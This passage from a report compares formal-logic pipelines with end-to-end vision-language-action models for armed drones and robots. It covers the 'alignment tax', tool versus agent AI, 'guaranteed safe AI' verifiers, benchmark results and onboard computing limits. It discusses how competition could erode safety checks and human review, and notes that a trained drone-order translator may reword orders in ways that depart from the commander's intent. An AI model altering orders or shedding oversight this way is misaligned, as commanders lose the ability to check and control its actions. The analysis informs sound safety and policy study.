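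Armed drones could follow the same pattern. Suppose a drone picks the wrong target in 5 percent of attacks, so commanders use it only 20 times a year, in empty country, and expect one mistake. A safety filter then cuts the error rate to 1 percent. Commanders now trust the drone near villages and use it 500 times a year, with five expected mistakes. Whether that is worse overall depends on what the extra 480 attacks achieve and what would have replaced them. The X-62A's safety trips also made its testers bolder, but that aircraft had a pilot on board.

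### The alignment tax

AI safety researchers call the burden of making a system behave as people intend the "alignment tax". In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, divides it into lost performance, extra development effort and extra time before release. He warns that such taxes hinder adoption in competitive markets. Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) similarly separates performance, cost and date when comparing a safer system with its rivals.

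Time may be the hardest of these for a formal layer to handle. If an enemy changes its decoys every two weeks and engineers need six weeks to build and test a new predicate, the checked system will always be behind, even if it performs better on the day it is finished.

Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, says researchers can lower the tax by designing algorithms that are easier to align from the start or by finding ways to transform existing algorithms into aligned ones. The translate-then-execute pipeline is an example of the first approach, and a safety filter around a finished vision-language-action model resembles the second. *The case for a negative alignment tax* disputes the common assumption that the best possible tax is zero. If an aligned system can outperform an unaligned one, competition favours the aligned system, as in the last row of the table above.

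### Tools, agents and bounded services

The essayist Gwern Branwen is much more pessimistic about keeping AI systems within limits. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is about the proposal to build only "tool AIs", which give people information and leave the actions to them. Gwern argues that "agent AIs", which act by themselves, will beat tool AIs in two ways.

The first is speed. Under Amdahl's law, a process can't run faster than its slowest step allows, so if a human accounts for half the time a decision takes, perfecting everything else can at most double the speed. The human's contribution also shrinks as the machine improves. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, the humans at first chose most of the moves, but by around 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes.

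Gwern's second reason is that agents also become better at the work that tools do. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run will learn more than one that passively receives data. An agent can always choose to only give advice, so Gwern reasons that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, adds in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that turning a tool into an agent is trivial. Someone only has to ask the tool, in a loop, for the best next action as a series of robot commands.

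The argument about speed applies far more strongly to some parts of a pipeline than to others. Suppose an order takes 60 seconds to process: 8 for translation, 2 for the automatic check and 50 for an officer to read the result. Removing the officer's review would make the process six times as fast, while removing the check would make it only about 3 percent faster. On this reasoning, an army seeking speed would most likely skip the review and would gain little from removing a quick automatic check.

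The argument that an agent can always match a tool holds for an ideal agent with enough data to learn when not to act. Real models can do worse with more freedom, as SELP's language model did without the veto.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, made the opposing case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that people want particular tasks done, and that a service that performs one task with limited time and resources is easier to test and replace than a general agent. He expects broad ability to come from combining many such services, including services that develop new ones. A competitor could then keep up without a single agent that has wide discretion. Drexler still accepts that agents pose a danger, and he treats its importance as "assumed, not debated" in a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*.

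A pipeline is a small example of Drexler's model, since its translator, detectors and planner each do a limited job. Because it is automated, it also avoids most of the delay that Gwern attributes to humans. The remaining dispute is whether the fixed connections between services lose too much information, as advocates of end-to-end models say formal specifications do. Drexler's model also doesn't protect against an army giving one service more authority than its designers intended.

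### "Guaranteed safe AI" and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes something close to a formal layer for advanced AI in general. The design has a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure. The paper credits the idea of separating specification, problem-solving and checking to an earlier proposal by Drexler.

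Specifications and verification methods also offer an answer to the argument from competition, because they are reusable. A developer who relies on extensive testing has to pay for it again with every new system, and so has an incentive to skimp on it. With reusable specifications and methods, each additional system should cost much less to check, so k in the race model would fall with every new version.

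Hatfield-Dodds replies that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. He also considers it "uncompetitive" to replace machine learning with explicit software for the tasks machine learning does best. His objection that even small language models are far too large to verify is weaker here, because Dalrymple and colleagues can verify an AI system's output without explaining how the system works internally.

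In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a comparable proof about how a machine will behave in the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults. But according to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80 percent.

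*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the proposal by distinguishing an exact model from a sound one. A sound model may be vague, as long as it leaves out nothing that can happen. A forecast that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be reliable without giving the temperature. If sensors show that events are departing from the model, a simpler backup controller takes over, like the backup manoeuvre in the Guardrails filter. With this backup, the checker only has to show that the vehicle will still be recoverable over the next few steps.

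Short horizons help because errors accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues state that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a proof over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this minimum is 99 percent over 10 steps but 37 percent over 1,000.

The reply is convincing for altitude limits and geofences, where physics supplies a sound model, but much less so for combat as a whole. Even according to the same defence, the approach is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, and a battle depends heavily on that. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow specifications in which a neural network determines whether a human concept applies. This may be the only practical way to define "threat", but it is also the last step of the erosion described above. The two cases differ in how many decisions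 depend on the network, which a formula doesn't show.

The main programme to fund this work has since changed its strategy. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explained that AI had advanced faster than its planners expected. Its programme director, Nora Ammann, reported in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that timely international agreement had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools that let AI agents do more formal modelling and verification, and do it faster. It has in effect given up on an agreement that would stop everyone from cutting safety, and is instead trying to reduce the time and effort safety takes. This is a sensible response if the erosion argument is right.

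### Whether commanders would refuse

Military supporters of formal limits doubt that armies would remove them, because commanders don't want weapons they can't predict. Lieutenant General Donovan's demand for a human who always understands the system reflects this view. A commander has to place soldiers near these vehicles and time other attacks around them, so a drone that might leave its post without warning is less useful, even if it flies well. In the race model, this would make k negative. Even Gwern accepts that fear of rare disasters, or of an enemy hacking a whole fleet, may slow the adoption of agents.

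But a commander who has watched a drone behave well on 100 missions may consider it predictable without any formal proof. The preference for predictability therefore protects the formal layer only if commanders find that drones without one surprise them more often.

Governments have also set caution aside before when the need was urgent. Stafford and colleagues recall that President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that a breakdown in communications couldn't delay them. Eisenhower knew that this raised the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command" starting an unintended nuclear war. They also point to the first nuclear test, in July 1945, which went ahead while some physicists still worried about a global catastrophe. Fear of a German bomb had helped to drive the project, but its leaders were still willing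 to take risks two months after Germany had surrendered.

Drones may be a more recent case. Gwern sees signs that operational pressure is turning the people who oversee American drones into "rubberstamps", although the Pentagon long promised to keep a human in the decision. Donovan was setting terms for software the Pentagon had not yet bought, while Gwern describes a force already at war and short of staff. Both can be right, because the same army may insist on a formal layer when it buys a vehicle and start to relax it after its first heavy losses.

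## Which design completes more tasks in direct comparisons

An army has less reason to remove a formal layer if vehicles with one complete more missions. Several research groups have given planners and end-to-end models the same tasks, nearly always with a robot arm at a table or in a simulator. The planners have mostly done better when a task took many steps or the instruction needed some interpretation. The end-to-end models have done better at simple tasks, with awkwardly shaped objects, and in settings that closely matched their training data.

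### Planning from photographs

*Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether formal translation helps when a model has to work out the starting situation from images. It uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which a domain file lists what must be true before each action and what the action changes, and a problem file lists the objects, the starting conditions and the goal. A solver then searches for a series of actions that leads from the starting conditions to the goal.

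The researchers supplied the domain file, the images and an instruction in English. In five pipelines, a vision-language model wrote the problem file, either directly or after first describing the scene, and a solver produced the plan. In a sixth arrangement, the model wrote the plan itself. The test covered two models, GPT-5.2 and the openly available Qwen3-VL-235B, and three sets of problems:

- 10 problems with simulated blocks
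- 102 problems with real blocks, each shown in four photographs from different angles, which took 12 steps on average
- 150 household tasks in a simulator, with four to six images each

All five pipelines beat direct planning on every set, whichever model they used. Every problem file was valid PDDL, so the remaining failures came from errors in how the scene was described. The models left out true facts more often than they invented false ones. For example, a block standing alone on the table requires two facts, that it is on the table and that nothing is on top of it. The models often gave only one, and the solver then found no plan. Qwen described the starting conditions much less accurately than the goals, so vision was its main weakness. GPT-5.2 described both about equally well, although it still had difficulty with complicated scenes with several views.

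He and colleagues limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, which left little room for reasoning. They note that text-only language models often plan well when they can reason at length, so a current model with a higher token limit would probably narrow the gap. The direct planner also produced a list of named actions instead of controlling a robot as a VLA does, so the experiment shows the value of a solver but does not compare a pipeline with a VLA.

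### The Towers of Hanoi

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two designs using a simulated robot arm and a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The robot has to move a stack of blocks from one platform to another, one at a time, without placing a larger block on a smaller one. A stack of n blocks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three blocks and 15 for four.

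The first system combined a PDDL planner with an object detector and small trained networks for picking up and placing blocks. The second was the VLA π0, which the researchers trained further on the puzzle and which received only the order "Play Towers of Hanoi". The third was another copy of π0 that received one instruction at a time from a perfect plan, such as to pick up the blue block. These are the success rates, in percent, over 50 attempts:

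| Task | Planner with trained skills | VLA alone | VLA following a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99 | 87 | 60 |
| Three blocks | 95 | 34 | 0 |
| Four blocks (not in training) | 78 | 0 | 0 |

All three systems used the same arm, two cameras and movement format. The VLAs had more training data, with 300 recorded episodes that included complete three-block games. The planner's system had 50 recordings of single blocks being stacked, labelled by a person, and inferred the rules from them.

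The third column shows that putting a formal layer above a VLA does not guarantee success, because the plan was always right but the model could not carry it out. Duggan and colleagues suggest that the variety of blocks and positions within each type of command made its movements less precise, while the other VLA had partly memorised the three-block game. In the four-block game, both VLAs tended to move the first block to the right-hand platform, as in the three-block game they were trained on, even though the plan specified the middle one. This fits Wulff and Cangelosi's finding that changing an object's name in a command may have little effect on a VLA's actions.

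It is less clear how much of the planner's lead comes from planning itself. Most VLA failures came from imprecise grasping and placing, not from choosing the wrong move, so part of the lead reflects better motor skills. The planner also received the start and goal in formal terms, so the test did not cover translating language into a specification. A puzzle with fixed rules suits a planner well. Some of the researchers had also developed the winning method. The researchers left a default data conversion setting on, although it was meant for a different format, but they report that switching it off did not change the overall pattern.

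*Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025) applies the method beyond puzzles, to loading and unloading pallets with a forklift, and reports high success rates after as few as five demonstrations.

However, a planner does not need human-readable conditions. *Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026) describes a real robot arm that completed the whole four-disk puzzle. Its planner used a model learned from recordings of the arm's own play to link observed moves into a full solution. This supports planning ahead in long tasks, but a commander could not review such a plan as they could a formula.

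### TiPToP against a leading VLA

*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison on real robots. It compares π0.5-DROID with TiPToP, a translate-then-execute pipeline for robot arms. In TiPToP, a vision-language model identifies the objects on the table and turns the instruction into predicates such as On(crackers, tray). A planner then looks for a series of actions that makes the predicates true, including moving other objects out of the way, and calculates a path that avoids collisions. TiPToP used no robot training data, while π0.5-DROID had trained on 350 hours of demonstrations with the same type of arm.

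Each system ran 165 trials across 28 tabletop scenes, with the same instructions and starting positions. TiPToP viewed the scene once, through a calibrated stereo camera on its wrist, while the VLA received a continuous view from a wrist camera and a second camera nearby.

| Kind of task | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: move one object | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Distractors: ignore other objects | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
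| Interpretation: for example, find the largest toy | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Several steps | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| All tasks | 98 of 165 | 55 of 165 |

A separate team at the University of Pennsylvania, whose members are also co-authors, ran 15 of the scenes. TiPToP succeeded in 42 of their 75 trials and the VLA in 27. In the eight scenes that the developers ran on their own robot, TiPToP succeeded in 28 of 40 trials and the VLA in 9. The smaller lead in the Pennsylvania trials is probably a better guide to what a new user would see, but the scenes differed, so the gap between the two results doesn't prove that the developers favoured their system.

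The VLA won six of the 28 scenes, for reasons that would matter outdoors. TiPToP represented each object as a solid shape without hollows, which fits a banana poorly. It failed all ten attempts to put a banana in a bin, while the VLA succeeded in nine. TiPToP also carried out its whole plan without observing the scene again, so it continued even if an object slipped from its gripper, whereas the VLA could try again. In moving red cubes to a plate, the VLA succeeded in all five trials and TiPToP in one.

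Shen and colleagues also tested TiPToP on MolmoSpaces, an independent simulated benchmark, in 9,000 attempts at picking up and placing objects. TiPToP succeeded in 46 percent of them and π0.5-DROID in 14 percent. Another VLA, WALL-OSS-0.5, reached 41 percent and beat TiPToP at the simplest tasks, so beating one VLA is weak evidence about VLAs in general. MolmoBot, a VLA trained on data from the benchmark's own simulators, had the highest success rate, at 60 percent. TiPToP beat it only at placing one object next to another.

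MolmoBot's result supports using end-to-end models where an army can collect plenty of data, such as on its own bases and supply routes. It is weaker evidence for using them in enemy territory. The comparison also left out the benchmark's tasks of opening and closing things, which TiPToP could not do.

These head-to-head tests left out much of what VLAs should be good at. Shen and colleagues themselves propose using trained models for folding, handling cables, opening doors and drawers, and other work that involves continuous contact, but none of the tests covered such work. None involved fast flight or driving over unmapped ground either. AerialVLA did well on unfamiliar maps, but it was compared only with other trained models. The strongest case for VLAs therefore remains largely untested against a planner.

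### When the scene changes

Standard tests can make a VLA look more adaptable than it is. Many VLA developers use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in which the test scenes closely resemble the training scenes. Two harder versions, LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, change the conditions. According to Hochedel and Lalonde, LIBERO-PRO revealed weaknesses that the simpler tests had missed. *NS-VLA* (2026) reports that single-network VLAs averaged below 35 percent in each of the seven categories of LIBERO-Plus. The paper's own model, which first divides an order into basic steps, scored highest in all seven and led by more than 25 points in five. The model's developers had an interest in that result, but other evidence supports the same conclusion.

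*Evolve Vision-Language-Action Model into an Agent with On-the-fly Tool-use* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes of viewpoint and starting position are especially damaging. The TiPToP comparison found a similar effect in a MolmoSpaces variant with random camera positions, where WALL-OSS-0.5 fell from about 47 percent to 30 percent at picking up objects, while TiPToP lost no more than about 2 points. MolmoBot also lost only a few points, so suitable training can prevent most of the damage. Drones need this robustness because they see their surroundings from a new angle on every flight.

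Ding and colleagues reduced the problem by giving a VLA ordinary software tools. Before it acts, the model can brighten a dark image, call an object detector, turn its camera or return the arm to its starting position. They report success rates 20 percent higher than mainstream models in tests that included picking up objects in the dark from new viewpoints. The VLA still chooses the movements, but some of the improvement comes from separate modules that end-to-end designs were supposed to make unnecessary.

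In June 2026 trials by Hochedel and Lalonde, OpenVLA transferred badly to a real UR5e industrial arm. Without further training, it moved the arm steadily in one direction and then stalled. Moving the objects on the table made no visible difference to the arm's path. Hochedel and Lalonde then trained the model on their own recordings, and its accuracy on the training data soon reached 100 percent. It did about as well in training when they replaced the camera images with black ones, which suggests it had learned the usual movements without learning to use the camera.

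A revised version, OpenVLA-OFT, made smoother movements but drifted further from the correct path as each small error affected the next step. A much smaller network, trained on the same recordings, was steadier than either VLA. That network is also an end-to-end model, so its steadiness is not evidence in favor of planners. The trials had no success counts, used small sets of recordings, and tested a model family from 2024.

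### Rewording vague orders for drones

Changes in wording can harm a model's performance as much as changes in the scene. In *Speaking the Navigator's Language*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied OpenFly-Agent, a model trained to steer a simulated drone by following English instructions. It was trained on detailed instructions, such as one to turn right and fly 30 metres to a grey rectangular building with a flat roof. A person would more naturally say, "Fly toward the building ahead."

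Sixteen people wrote natural instructions for 203 flights, while the routes, starting positions and navigation model stayed the same. A flight succeeded if it ended within 20 metres of the goal. The success rate fell from 31 percent with the detailed instructions to 11 percent with the natural ones.

Their remedy, the Trajectory-Grounded Instruction Translator (TGIT), leaves the navigation model unchanged and rewrites each order before take-off. TGIT is a vision-language model that receives the short order and images of the scene. Its training worked as follows:

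1. A language model shortened detailed instructions to resemble the way people write.
2. The researchers picked 100 cases in which the drone succeeded with the detailed version and failed with the short one. The drone was therefore capable of the flight, and the wording had caused the failure.
3. In each of five rounds, TGIT wrote three new versions of 20 short orders, and the drone flew all of them in the simulator.
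4. A score combined success, the efficiency of the route and the final distance from the goal. Training then made TGIT more likely to produce the kind of wording that had scored well.

TGIT raised success on the artificially shortened orders from 15.27 to 37.93 percent, or from 31 to 77 of the 203 flights. It also raised success on the human-written orders to 33 percent, although it had not trained on them. Asking a language model to rewrite the shortened orders achieved 20 percent. Training TGIT to imitate good instructions achieved 30 percent, so flying the different versions and comparing the results improved performance further. In scenes new to both the translator and the navigation model, success rose from 5 to 21 percent.

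The 38 percent is also higher than the 31 percent for the original detailed instructions, but the difference is only 14 flights and could be partly chance. Translation could not make up for a weak navigation model. Another model, AirVLN-Agent, had zero success in new scenes however the order was worded.

TGIT is good evidence that a separate translation step can help, but its output is English rather than a formal specification, so no software can check it against a plan. Training also rewards wording that gets this particular drone to the right place, even if that wording departs from the order. If the translator adds "turn right" to an order that never mentioned a direction, a commander would have to read the new text to notice. For military use, a translator could fill in missing details from the scene but write them as predicates that a person or a program can review.

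### How errors compound

Both designs become less reliable as more steps have to succeed. Suppose a pipeline's perception and translation each succeed 90 percent of the time, and its planning and execution each succeed 95 percent of the time. The pipeline then succeeds with probability 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.73. An end-to-end model that has to get ten successive actions right, each with probability 0.90, succeeds with probability 0.90^10, or about 0.35.

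The 95 percent execution rate covers the pipeline's whole series of movements. If it applied to each of ten actions instead, the pipeline's success rate would be only about 46 percent, so these figures don't show that pipelines are twice as good. A planner's advantage is that it works out the sequence once, so a longer task doesn't add new chances of getting the order wrong.

Multiplying the rates assumes that the failures are independent. If they tend to happen together, for example because fog makes every module fail at once, all four modules could succeed on up to 90 percent of missions. If no two modules ever failed on the same mission, the figure would be 70 percent. For the ten actions, the possible range is 0 to 90 percent, so the 35 percent result depends much more on the assumption of independence.

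In the seven-move Towers of Hanoi game, each system's single-move success rate roughly predicts how often it finished. The VLA succeeded on 87 percent of single moves, which would give 38 percent over seven moves, and it achieved 34 percent. The planner's system succeeded on 99 percent, which would give 93 percent, and it achieved 95 percent. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but the VLA's were not. Many of its attempts failed within the first 4 of 14 steps (each move is a pick and a place), and those that got further usually finished. For the unfamiliar four-block game, the same calculation predicts 12 percent for the VLA and 86 percent for the planner's system, but they achieved 0 and 78 percent.

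A vehicle's ability to correct its own mistakes can affect task completion more than the choice of design does. If it notices and corrects a share r of its mistakes, the success rate of each action rises from p to p + (1 − p) × r. With p at 0.90, correcting half the mistakes raises the chance of completing ten actions in a row from 35 to 60 percent, and correcting 80 percent of them raises it to 82 percent. An error can also make later ones more likely, as with the drifting UR5e arm, because it leaves the robot in positions its training never covered.

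TiPToP shows what recovery could do for a pipeline. In a separate set of 173 trials, Shen and colleagues traced each of its 55 failures to one cause:

- 31 to a missed or unstable grasp
- 13 to a wrong estimate of an object's shape
- 6 to the vision-language model's detection of objects
- 5 to the planner

If TiPToP could retry each failed grasp once, with the same chance of success, its overall success rate would rise from 68 to about 82 percent. Some objects would roll out of reach, so the real gain would be smaller. A pipeline can also look again after each step, and ViTL already replans whenever it finds a new object or fails to reach one.

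### From a tabletop to a contested field

Planners keep track of long orders, and this is the finding that carries over best to uncrewed vehicles. A supply robot that has to visit three posts in sequence and avoid a bridge must remember its orders and carry them out in the right sequence, as must a robot arm working with a stack of blocks. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes VLAs as able to perform short skills but brittle in long procedures with conditions and dependencies.

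The planners' success rates carry over much less well to drones. TiPToP's camera was close to stationary objects, so a single view was enough. A drone has to identify moving vehicles at long range, through dust or trees. Perception is therefore a larger part of the problem, and a planner doesn't improve it. Plans also go out of date sooner when the vehicles are moving, which favours any system that keeps processing new images.

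A drone's average success rate can overstate how well it would perform against an opponent. Suppose a drone succeeds 90 percent of the time in nine kinds of conditions and 10 percent of the time in a tenth. If all ten are equally common, its average is 82 percent, but an enemy who can create the tenth condition at will can reduce that to 10 percent. A VLA might fail this way when the viewpoint or background is unusual, and a pipeline might fail when a decoy reliably triggers one of its predicates. None of the experiments above included an opponent looking for such weaknesses, so they cannot show which design would perform better against one.

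A fair military comparison would put both designs on the same vehicle, with the same sensors and onboard computer. The teams should have the same budget and deadline, rather than the same amount of training data, because the end-to-end model needs demonstrations while the pipeline needs engineers to write predicates and build detectors. They should also have equal budgets and deadlines for adapting to a change that testers announce late. Both teams should be free to use safety filters and to retry failed steps. The comparison should also include a combined design and a version of the pipeline with its formal checks switched off.

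Soldiers should write the test orders without knowing which system will receive them, and some orders should be vague, conditional or impossible. A separate opposing team should have time to study each system and adapt to it. Testers should use independent recordings to score what the vehicles did, and count violations of limits separately from unfinished missions. They should also count refusals separately, because refusing an impossible order is correct but refusing an urgent one may lead to deaths.

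Such a trial would have to be large. If one design completes 60 percent of missions and the other 50 percent, testers need nearly 400 missions with each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the rates were 60 and 40 percent, they would need about 95 missions with each. These numbers apply to one set of conditions, and an opponent who adapts during the trial would keep changing those conditions.

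## Which design fits the computing power, reaction time and radio links of a field vehicle

A fair trial would give both designs the same onboard computer. This would limit an end-to-end model more, because its large network has to run while the vehicle moves, whereas a pipeline can finish using its language model before launch, at a base with mains power and a good connection.

### What has to run on board

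Translating a command into a formula can take very little computing. Schön and colleagues built a translator for small computers, based on a network with 421 million parameters, that classifies text instead of generating it. For a mine-rover command, it answers a fixed list of questions, such as whether the command forbids a place and which one, and ordinary software assembles the formula from the answers. The network processes the command only once, however long the list. On a Raspberry Pi 5, this took 1.3 seconds and 9 joules per command. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the same data, took 6.4 seconds and made more mistakes.

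The classifier loses its speed advantage on sentences that no list of questions covers, because it has to build the formula level by level. One example is a rule that after each visit to a certain street, the robot must stay out of a parking lot until it has reached a certain house. On unfamiliar nested sentences, the classifier took 7.5 seconds on the Raspberry Pi and the language model took 1.9, although the classifier was still more accurate.

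VLAs need a much bigger computer. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) timed them on the Jetson AGX Thor, a powerful Nvidia computer for robots. One pass through the network took 77 milliseconds for X-VLA, 405 for π0.5 and 523 for FastWAM. NORA-1.5 also took 405 milliseconds, but it produces only five actions per pass, while π0.5 produces 50. In the LIBERO simulator, where the robot carries out an action every 50 milliseconds, π0.5 therefore produces actions faster than the robot uses them, and NORA-1.5 produces them too slowly. However, a robot that carries out all 50 of π0.5's actions moves for 2.5 seconds without using a new image.

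Memory often slows these models more than arithmetic does. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) estimates the shortest possible time for a pass by taking, for each block of the network, the longer of two times:

T = sum over blocks of max(operations ÷ computing speed, bytes ÷ memory bandwidth)

The Thor is rated to compute slightly faster than the RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card, but it moves data at less than a sixth of the speed. The docking model needs at least 108 milliseconds on the card and 340 on the Thor. It actually took 225 milliseconds on the card, about twice the minimum. If the same ratio held on the Thor, it would take about 700 milliseconds there.

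A smaller model would help with this, as would storing each of the model's numbers in fewer bits, but a faster processor would not help much. The model in *LiteVLA-Edge* (2026) has only 256 million parameters, stored in 4 bits each, and makes a decision in 150 milliseconds on a Jetson Orin, an older and smaller computer than the Thor. The drone model in *LiteVLA-H* (2026) produces a single action in 51 milliseconds on the same family of computers. It takes 150 to 165 milliseconds when it also has to describe the scene in sentences, so *LiteVLA-H* schedules descriptions less often than actions.

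Power is a harder limit for small aircraft. According to *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026), a drone 10 centimetres across draws about 5 watts in total, one of 25 centimetres about 50 watts, and one of 50 centimetres 100 watts or more. At its rated 130 watts, the Thor would more than double a 100-watt drone's power consumption and cut its flight time by more than half, before counting the computer's weight. The 9 joules for translating a rover command would run the Thor for 0.07 seconds. The pipeline also uses energy to run its detectors throughout the mission, but a detector can be a much smaller network than a VLA. The hardware argument for pipelines is therefore strong for small drones but weak for ground vehicles, because a truck can power either design.

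A ground station can get round the power limit by doing the computing and sending the results to the drone by radio. The nano-drone paper lists the drawbacks: the delay keeps a tiny drone within a few tens of metres of its base station, noise corrupts the data, an enemy can listen in or block the signal, and the transmitter uses a good deal of power. Larger drones can carry better radios, but their signals can be blocked too. The two-second plans that FlowVLA receives from its ground station would carry a drone flying at 15 metres per second another 30 metres after the link failed. An ordinary autopilot would then have to take over.

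### Distance covered while the software computes

Suppose a drone flies at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and its VLA makes 2.5 decisions a second, the midpoint of the two to three that VLA-AN makes on board. The drone travels 6 metres between decisions. If a person steps out just after the camera takes a picture, the model must finish processing that picture before it can start on one that shows the person, so the drone may travel up to 12 metres before it responds.

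Now suppose that a pipeline on the same drone receives a new order and takes five seconds to translate it. The drone covers 75 metres in that time. The same arithmetic applies to some of the measured times:

| Step | Computer | Time | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action from *LiteVLA-H* | Jetson AGX Orin | 0.05 s | 0.8 m |
| One pass of π0.5, in *VLA-HWBench* | Jetson AGX Thor | 0.41 s | 6 m |
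| Translating a rover command, in Schön and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 | 1.3 s | 20 m |
| Translating an unfamiliar nested sentence, in the same study | Raspberry Pi 5 | 7.5 s | 112 m |

A fast low-level controller reduces both problems. If it corrects the flight 50 times a second, the drone moves only 0.3 metres between corrections. While the VLA is computing, the controller keeps the drone on its last planned path and can stop it if a depth sensor detects an obstacle. With a pipeline, the old formula still applies during translation, and the controller can slow the drone down. If the drone brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it stops after three seconds and 22.5 metres, instead of flying 75 metres. A fixed-wing drone would have to circle instead of stopping.

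The controller can't make up for every delay, because it can keep the drone out of a tree but has no information about whether the vehicle on the road is an ambulance. *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (Sodre, Barcelona and colleagues, 2026) tested how much delay is tolerable when a vision-language model occasionally advises a fast controller. In the simulator, the controller ran 30 to 50 times a second and flew a drone indoors at about 0.5 metres per second. The drone drifts off course by roughly its speed multiplied by the model's response time, so with 2.5 metres to spare, the model has about five seconds to respond.

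The largest model tested, with 11 billion parameters, answered in 3.3 seconds on a desktop computer, and the drone completed every mission. On a laptop with too little graphics memory, the same model took 31 seconds and the drone completed 31 percent of missions. A model with 1.8 billion parameters took 2.4 seconds on the laptop and the drone completed 80 percent, but only about a sixth of the model's answers were in the required format. The controller discarded the rest, so the controller was probably the main reason for the 80 percent. The time limit also gets shorter as speed increases. At 15 metres per second, a vehicle would cover 2.5 metres in 0.17 seconds, which is less time than most of the VLAs above need for one pass.

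The two designs are slow in different circumstances. Under the Line Bravo order, a pipeline doesn't have to run its language model when a threat crosses the line. The detector sets "crossed" to true, the planner moves to the next state, and the drone can react as fast as the detector works. A VLA takes one or two passes to react to the crossing, and about as long to react to something its developers never considered. A pipeline may need a new formula for an event like that, and it may not react at all if nobody is there to give a new order.

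### How large the planning problem can become

A pipeline also has a computing bottleneck. Before it can plan, the software has to convert the formula into an automaton, and in the worst case the automaton's size grows extremely fast as the formula gets longer. Schön and colleagues name scalability and the difficulty of writing formulas as the two main obstacles to using formal methods.

The growth comes in two stages. Each state of the first automaton records which parts of the formula still have to come true, so a formula with n parts can produce up to 2^n states. That automaton is enough for planning a route through surroundings that don't react. If an enemy's moves matter, the planner usually needs a deterministic automaton, in which each event leads to exactly one next state. The second conversion produces one by tracking sets of the first automaton's states. There can be about 2^(2^n)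 such sets, which is more than four billion when n is 5.

Most real orders need far fewer states than this. The Line Bravo formula needs three: waiting, released and violated. An order to visit ten places in a fixed sequence needs 11, one for each number of places visited so far. An order to visit the same ten places in any sequence needs 1,024, because the automaton has to record which places the vehicle has visited. On a map with 10,000 cells, the planner may have to search 110,000 combinations of position and state for the fixed sequence and about 10 million for the free one. At an assumed million combinations a second, the first search takes 0.1 seconds and the second 10 seconds, which is longer than any of the translations above. A commander in a hurry can therefore avoid most of the search time by fixing the sequence, though the route may be longer.

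Engineers can also restrict what a specification may contain. For vehicles that have to react to others, they often use GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1. A GR(1) specification has the form "if the surroundings behave as assumed, the vehicle will behave as required". Both halves may state the starting conditions, what may change from one step to the next, and what must keep happening. For these specifications, the time to compute a controller grows only as a low power of the number of states, instead of doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

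Many orders fit this form once an engineer adds a little memory. For Line Bravo, the engineer could add a condition called "released", which starts false and becomes true for good as soon as "crossed" or "new_task" is true. The order is then a rule about single steps:

`ALWAYS ((NOT released) IMPLIES (hold AND low_power))`

The extra clause that requires a report after a crossing works in a similar way. The crossing sets a flag called "report_due", the drone's report clears it, and the specification requires that the flag never stay set forever.

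Even with GR(1), every added true-or-false condition can double the number of states. The mine rover's 36 conditions already allow too many combinations to list one by one, so the software has to handle large groups of states together or leave out conditions irrelevant to the order.

The pipeline can do most of this work before launch, as it can with translation. Running the finished automaton then takes little more than looking up the next state in a table. A blocked road usually requires a new route search but no new automaton. A changed order requires a new translation, a new automaton and a new plan, and the vehicle may have to produce all three on its onboard computer.

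### Orders and events after contact is lost

A pipeline with its orders on board can keep working when the radio link fails, and some vehicles operate without such a link. Intercepted Russian V2U drones lacked the parts an operator would need to control them, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. But a pipeline that relies on a language model at the base loses much of its advantage if the situation changes after contact is lost. For example, a soldier next to a supply robot may tell it to take a casualty instead of ammunition, or a bridge on the only permitted route may be gone.

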